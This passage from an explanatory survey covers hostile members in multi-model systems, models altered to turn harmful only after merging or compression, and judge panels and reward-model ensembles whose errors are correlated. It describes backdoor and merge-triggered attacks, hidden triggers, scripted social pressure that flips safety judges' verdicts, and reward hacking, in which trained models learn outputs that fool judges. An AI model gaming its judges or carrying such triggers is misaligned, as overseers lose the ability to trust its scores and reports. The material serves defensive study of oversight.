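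In the other defence, an outside supervisor rates each member's first answer, and the system drops the lowest-rated members. The supervisor was either a reward model, which is trained to score answers, or the ordinary 7B Qwen model acting as a judge.

On average, the defended systems reached about 95% of their original scores. The figure was 96.8% with a supervisor and about 4.5% lower without one. These figures are not the share of the lost score that the defence recovered. The undefended systems already kept about 84% of their original scores, by a similar calculation from the paper's results that caps each score at its original level.

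Safety recovered least: the defended systems reached 89.2% of their original CocoNot scores on average, and 75% in the worst case. In other tests, the supervisor raised scores well above the original level. For instance, the feedback system's HumanEval score rose from 64.3% without a hostile model to 87.9% with a hostile model and a supervisor. Dropping the lowest-rated members evidently removes weak honest models too, so part of the recovery comes from keeping better models.

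The hostile models were also easy to spot. One was the activation-steered model that got almost everything wrong. The other was trained with reinforcement learning to earn low scores from a reward model that later served as one of the supervisors.

Yang and colleagues tested these defences only on routing and text exchange, not on the logit and weight methods. A supervisor could in principle rate each member's own answers before the software averages their logits, but it would miss a member that answers well alone and causes harm only when combined with others.

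### Models that pass their tests alone

Other work from 2026 shows that attackers can also build hostile models for systems that join the models themselves. One route is the tokenizer transplant, which copies tokens from a donor model into another model's vocabulary so that the two can work together. In *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted a token that the donor almost never produced but that the receiving model often produced after the transplant. The effect was strong in 10 of 20 pairs of models. The other route is weight merging. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pairs of models before merging them. The altered models gave harmful answers to between 3% and 29% of harmful requests when tested separately, and to between 72% and 85% once merged. Merging the unaltered pairs gave at most 24%.

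Testing the models separately did show some effects of the alterations made by Li and colleagues. One Llama-2 model's rate of harmful answers had risen from 3.1% to 26.3% before any merging, and both altered Mistral models lost more than 14 points on a general-knowledge exam. A tester who could compare them with the original models would have had reason to be suspicious, but someone who downloads an unfamiliar model usually has no original to compare it with.

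Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) hid the change better in *All-in-One*. As released, their main models showed the unwanted behaviour in at most 6% of tests. Merging them with an ordinary model, or compressing them to save memory, raised the rate to at least 20% in 137 of 156 set-ups across four models.

The hostile models in *Among Us* did little damage when merged, but they were not designed to stay harmful after merging. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single hostile model to do so, without knowing how the victim would merge it. Jailbreaks against the merged model succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 20% for earlier methods. By default, testing the hostile model alone would reveal its weakness to jailbreaks, but an attacker can hide this weakness behind a trigger.

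These attacks change or join the models' weights, so their success rates do not carry over to systems that combine only probabilities. Testing each model separately can mislead for those systems too. For example, a released pair of models that attackers reverse includes a safety-trained model, which would pass a test of refusals. Separate tests are reliable when the system mixes the models' probabilities for whole texts, because its rate of harm is then the weighted average of the models' rates.

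*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a related result for AI agents that pool their capabilities. Two agents that cannot reach a forbidden goal alone can reach it together if the goal requires one capability from each. Checking each agent separately therefore doesn't guarantee that the pair is safe. Zhan and colleagues conclude that people should test models in the form in which they will run. For models whose probabilities are combined, that means testing the system with the members, combination rule and weights it will use, and testing it again when any of these change.

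## Panels of models that judge other models

A judge is a model that reads a request or another model's answer and returns a score or a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe". A judge panel combines the scores or verdicts of several judges. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of small models from different families. Across six datasets, the panel did better than the large judge at less than a seventh of the cost.

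A reward model is a judge that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that its score predicts which answer people would prefer. Developers use the score to pick the best of several answers or to reward a model during reinforcement learning. A reward-model ensemble merges the scores of several reward models into one.

The rules for combining tokens also work on verdicts. Because a verdict is a single short output, combining verdicts mostly avoids two problems that arise with long answers, which are errors building up over hundreds of tokens and a lack of overlap between models in consensus sampling.

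### Adding up the evidence

Suppose one request in 100 violates a rule, so the prior odds of a violation are 1 to 99. A judge flags violations ten times as often as it flags harmless requests. This factor of 10 is the flag's likelihood ratio. If $L_k$ is the likelihood ratio of judge $k$'s verdict and the judges are independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{violation}\mid\text{verdicts})}{P(\text{no violation}\mid\text{verdicts})}=\log\frac{1}{99}+\sum_k\log L_k$$

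One flag raises the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of 9%. Three independent flags raise them to 1,000 to 99, or 91%. Judges are independent here if, once the truth is known, one judge's verdict gives no further information about another's. Judges who agree because they are all correct can still be independent.

Adding the judges' log-odds is a product of experts with only two possible outputs, but the prior must be counted only once. If three judges each start from a prior of 1% and report a probability of 9%, every report already includes the prior. Multiplying the odds from the three reports therefore counts the prior three times and gives odds of about 1 to 970, or 0.1%. Dividing out the two extra copies of the prior odds brings the result back to 91%.

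If the three judges are copies of one model, their flags count as a single piece of evidence, and the correct probability is 9%, which is what a product with weights of one third gives. If the judges partly repeat one another, the total weight should be between 1 and the number of judges. For $K$ equally reliable judges whose scores have normally distributed errors, with a correlation of ρ between any two judges' errors, the sum of the log-likelihood ratios should be divided by $1+(K-1)\rho$. At ρ = 0.4, three scores that each have a likelihood ratio of 10 support a probability of only 32%.

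### Mean, median and minimum

Suppose three judges score a harmful answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Two working judges give it 0.1 and 0.2, and a faulty one gives it 1.0. The mean is 0.43, the median 0.2 and the minimum 0.1, so a system with a pass mark of 0.4 lets the answer through only if it uses the mean. Now suppose the working judges give a harmless answer 0.8 and 0.9 and the faulty one gives it 0. The mean is 0.57, the median 0.8 and the minimum 0, so the system blocks the answer only if it uses the minimum.

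As in a mixture, a faulty judge can move the mean score by at most its weight, which is $1/K$ for $K$ judges. This still matters in a small panel. With three judges and a pass mark of 0.5, a judge stuck at 1.0 lets through any answer that the other two rate above 0.25 on average, and a judge stuck at 0 blocks any answer that they rate below 0.75 on average.

When judges give yes-or-no verdicts, taking the minimum safety score means flagging anything that any judge flags. Taking the median is the same as a majority vote, and so is taking the mean with a pass mark of one half. The table assumes three independent judges that each flag 10% of harmless requests and miss 20% of harmful ones. It also shows what happens when one of them is replaced with a judge that always gives the same verdict.

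| Error rates in % | False alarms | Missed | False alarms, one stuck on "safe" | Missed, one stuck on "safe" | False alarms, one stuck on "unsafe" | Missed, one stuck on "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any judge flags (minimum) | 27.1 | 0.8 | 19.0 | 4.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Most judges flag (median, or mean at 0.5) | 2.8 | 10.4 | 1.0 | 36.0 | 19.0 | 4.0 |
| All judges flag (maximum) | 0.1 | 48.8 | 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 36.0 |

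Taking the minimum of the judges' scores misses the fewest violations, but its false alarms become a problem when violations are rare. If one request in 100 is harmful, about 96% of its flags are false even when all three judges are honest, compared with 76% for a majority vote.

Judge models differ widely in strictness. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the points it checked, GPT-5.4 Thinking 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7%. If a point had needed approval from all three, at most 41.7% could have passed. When judges hardly differ, how their scores are combined matters little. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used the mean of three judges' scores because the judges agreed so closely that the median had no clear advantage.

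When a panel uses its judges' lowest score, a hostile judge can block a single answer but cannot promote it, because scores for a single answer need no normalising. When the scores are used to choose among several answers, a hostile judge can make its favourite win by giving the alternatives 0, as it could with tokens, provided every honest judge gives the favourite more than 0. These limits come from the arithmetic, not from experiments with hostile judges.

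### Groups of reward models

Adding the same constant to all of a reward model's scores for the answers to a prompt doesn't change how the answers compare, as with logits. This is still true when several models' scores are averaged, but a median or minimum means little unless the models share a zero point. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore added a small penalty in training that pulls scores towards zero.

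Averaging rewards is also a product of experts over whole answers. The best model for reward $r_j$ is proportional to $p(y)\,e^{r_j(y)/\beta}$, as in the derivation behind proxy-tuning. Multiplying $J$ such models together, each with weight $1/J$, gives the best model for the average reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a more cautious reward, which for an ensemble with equal weights is

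$$\tilde r(y)=-\beta\log\Bigl(\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{-r_j(y)/\beta}\Bigr)$$

It approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks. It is the logarithm of the power mean from the family of combining rules, applied to $e^{r_j}$ with τ = −1/β.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much an ensemble helps in practice. They pretrained T5, an older language model, five times from different random starting points at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when choosing the best of 16 summaries, two of the largest models agreed only 40% of the time if they came from different pretraining runs, compared with 57% if they came from the same run.

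The table shows how often a much larger reward model preferred the chosen answer to one from the model before any selection. The ensembles have five members of 3 billion parameters each.

| Preferred answers in % | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Same pretraining run, mean | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Different pretraining runs, mean | 90.0 | 81.6 |
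| Different pretraining runs, median | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| Different pretraining runs, minimum | 88.3 | 79.2 |

Averaging the members' scores did best here, probably because every member was a competent model and the other rules discard some of their information. With the smallest reward models, however, taking the minimum did slightly better on summaries (72.7% against 72.1%). The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data, so it could share the members' errors, but a separately trained language model also preferred the ensembles' choices to single reward models' choices.

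Using reinforcement learning to train an assistant against the ensembles raised the share of replies formatted as lists to about 50%, although only about 8% of the replies in the preference data had this format. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward measured factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Averaging could not fix these habits because every member of the ensemble rewarded them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble converges to the model that best fits its members' average reward, including any bias they share.

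Multiplying the judges' verdicts failed in the same way. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4B Qwen model on school mathematics without showing it the right answers. Four models, including the one in training, judged whether each solution was correct, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes". Averaging log-probabilities amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so one judge could veto a bad solution, but only if it recognised that the solution was bad. Accuracy rose at first and later collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned formulaic arguments that most of the judges accepted even when the answer was wrong.

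### Why disagreement misses shared errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the error that judges share from the errors that differ between them. If each of $K$ judges has errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their mean error is

$$\sigma^2\Bigl(\frac1K+\frac{K-1}{K}\rho\Bigr)$$

With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.4, five judges reduce the variance $v$ of the mean error from 1 to 0.52, and no number of judges can reduce it below 0.4. The remaining error becomes more harmful as the search covers more answers. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best-scoring of $n$ answers is overrated by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, apart from any constant offset in the scores. For 64 answers, this limit is 2.9 with one judge, 2.1 with five and 1.8 with infinitely many.

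Disagreement among judges reveals only the errors they don't share. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores look the same as they would if long answers were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. A panel's average score may therefore be wrong even when all the judges agree, and it may be accurate when they disagree.

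### How alike the mistakes are

Using judges from different companies would solve the problem if their mistakes were unrelated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this by counting how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong, using two large collections of multiple-choice answers. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models that had neither in common.

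Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes the models' probabilities into account:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that two models pick the same option when each draws its answer from its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is that chance for two independent models with the same accuracies. A κ of 0 therefore means the models agree as often as their accuracies predict. Among 130 models sorted into five groups by accuracy, κ between models from different developers was higher in the more accurate groups.

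Judges also tend to give higher marks to models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key, and found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and marks after accounting for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The study does not establish that similarity causes the higher marks.

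### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the cost of shared errors for a panel directly. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets, mostly on whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer was the most common choice among 100 people. With an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between the judges' errors, the panel's effective number of votes is

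$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\bar\phi}$$

On the main dataset, $\bar\phi$ was 0.39 and the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. Groups of ten human answers were worth four to six. The table also includes a fourth test, in which the judges chose the better of two replies.

| Correct verdicts in % | Main dataset | Second sentence dataset | Choosing an explanation | Choosing the better reply |
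|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Picking the best judge requires knowing the right answers, so an operator could not always match the second row. Even so, the panel did almost no better than its best member. All nine judges agreed on 319 items of the main dataset and were wrong on 9.1% of them, while independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Weighting judges by accuracy raised the panel's score by at most 0.2 points. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

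Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

A simple model in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also shows the gap between independent and correlated judges. By its formula, if nine judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 98% of the time when they are independent and 84% of the time when their correlation is 0.4.

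Narrow majorities deserve extra caution. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a panel checking computer code rejected 33.7% of correct programs when the vote was close, compared with 7.5% when it was not. It accepted 53.6% of faulty programs in close votes, compared with 39.1% in other votes.

Low agreement between judges does not show that they are independent. Seven safety judges in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) had an agreement score of only 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judges with different definitions of harm would produce such a score, and a majority vote among them mixes those definitions. The researchers kept only the replies that either no judge or at least five judges called harmful.

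### When a weaker judge helps

Suppose two independent judges are each right 90% of the time. Adding a third that is right 60% of the time raises the majority's accuracy to 91.8%, because the weak judge decides only when the strong ones disagree. Adding two weak judges to one strong judge lowers accuracy from 90% to 79.2%, because the weak ones can outvote it. Weighting each vote by the log-odds that the judge is right prevents this, because the strong judge then has a weight of 2.2 and each weak one 0.4.

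A less accurate judge can improve a panel more than a more accurate one if its errors differ from those of the other judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that all 32 of their models together were worth only about two votes on the sentence tasks. They then took panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members, swapping judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy for judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. Accuracy rose in all eight cases, though only by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the strong judges had been making the same mistakes as one another. They used the correct answers to choose the replacements, so an operator would need some labelled examples to do the same.

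Giving the judges different instructions can help too. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), panels whose judges differed in other settings as well as the model were less biased in rating sentiment and toxicity than panels whose judges differed only in the model.

A weak judge is more likely to harm a panel when all its judges must accept an answer. Suppose a panel accepts 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. Adding a judge that rejects a fifth of all answers at random lowers these figures to 72% and 32%, so the panel rejects another 18% of all good answers but only another 8% of all bad ones. Adding a judge that accepts everything has no effect. A new judge improves the panel's ability to tell good answers from bad ones only if it rejects enough of the bad answers that the other judges accept.

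*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested every possible panel of six open models, under the rule that a panel accepted a database query only if all its members did. The panels judged 492 queries, which the researchers also ran on ten test databases to determine which were correct. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best panels of two or three accepted somewhat fewer wrong queries and still accepted nearly all the correct ones. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected more correct ones. Panels that included the models weakest at writing queries tended to be among the worst of their size.

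When most judges are too lenient, a majority vote is too lenient as well. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges recognised more than 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges marked invalid raised this to 30.9%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback.

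The veto caught less of the invalid feedback because the judges shared errors. If 14 independent judges each caught 25% of the invalid feedback, four or more of them would object to 48% of it. Independence would have made the majority vote worse, because at least half the judges would object to only 4%. Adding independent judges improves a majority vote only when each judge is right more than half the time on the cases in question.

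Kohli, Ullah and Serwadda used ordinary models, as did Jain and colleagues, and neither group added a judge built to exploit the voting rule. Their results are direct evidence about weak and correlated judges, but we can only infer from the formulas how well a median or a capped sum of log-odds would withstand a hostile judge.

### Misleading every judge at once

An attacker may not need to control any judge if all of them read the same misleading text. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters classify items from six safety datasets as safe or unsafe. The models then classified each item again after reading a scripted message from six invented colleagues, who either abstained or all gave the wrong answer. The panel flagged an item if at least four models did.

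| Harmless items flagged, in % | Average judge | Panel | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 36.4 | 21.6 | 8.6 |
| Colleagues abstain | 56.5 | 43.0 | 43.9 |
| Colleagues give the wrong answer | 87.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The panel reduced false alarms in the first two conditions and increased them in the last. The prediction in the last row matches the result because the message had already made most judges wrong about harmless items, and a majority vote then amplifies the error even if the remaining errors are independent. The share of harmful items that the panel missed rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. The judges were much easier to push towards "unsafe" than towards "safe". When the suggested verdict differed from their own, 75% adopted it if it was "unsafe" and 17% if it was "safe".

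Among newer models, GPT-5.4 mini changed its verdict on 12% to 58% of harmless items, depending on the dataset, and GPT-4.1 mini on 8% to 20%. Telling one of the open models to think independently reversed only 44% of its changed verdicts. Giving each judge its own context, without the others' discussion, would prevent judges from influencing each other this way, but a misleading passage in the item itself would still reach all of them.

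### Checking judges against known answers

Information from outside the panel can correct errors that its members share. In the mathematics experiment, adding three more judges had not prevented the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts also trained a model that was its own only judge, but included the right answer in a small share of the judging prompts. When 10% of the prompts included the answer, accuracy stayed stable during long training, and when 1% did, accuracy declined only slightly.

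Afrin and Shihab show that if researchers measure a panel against one stronger judge, random errors in that judge's scores look like an error shared by the whole panel. Comparing the panel with two sources, such as a program that checks answers and a separate model, removes this effect if the sources' errors are independent of each other and of the panel's.

Jain and colleagues wanted to know what share of a model's feedback was valid. They used human labels to estimate how often each judge wrongly accepts or rejects feedback, then corrected for those errors. With labels for five models' feedback, this method estimated the share to within 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the best veto rule and 4.8 for a majority vote on the same repaired data.
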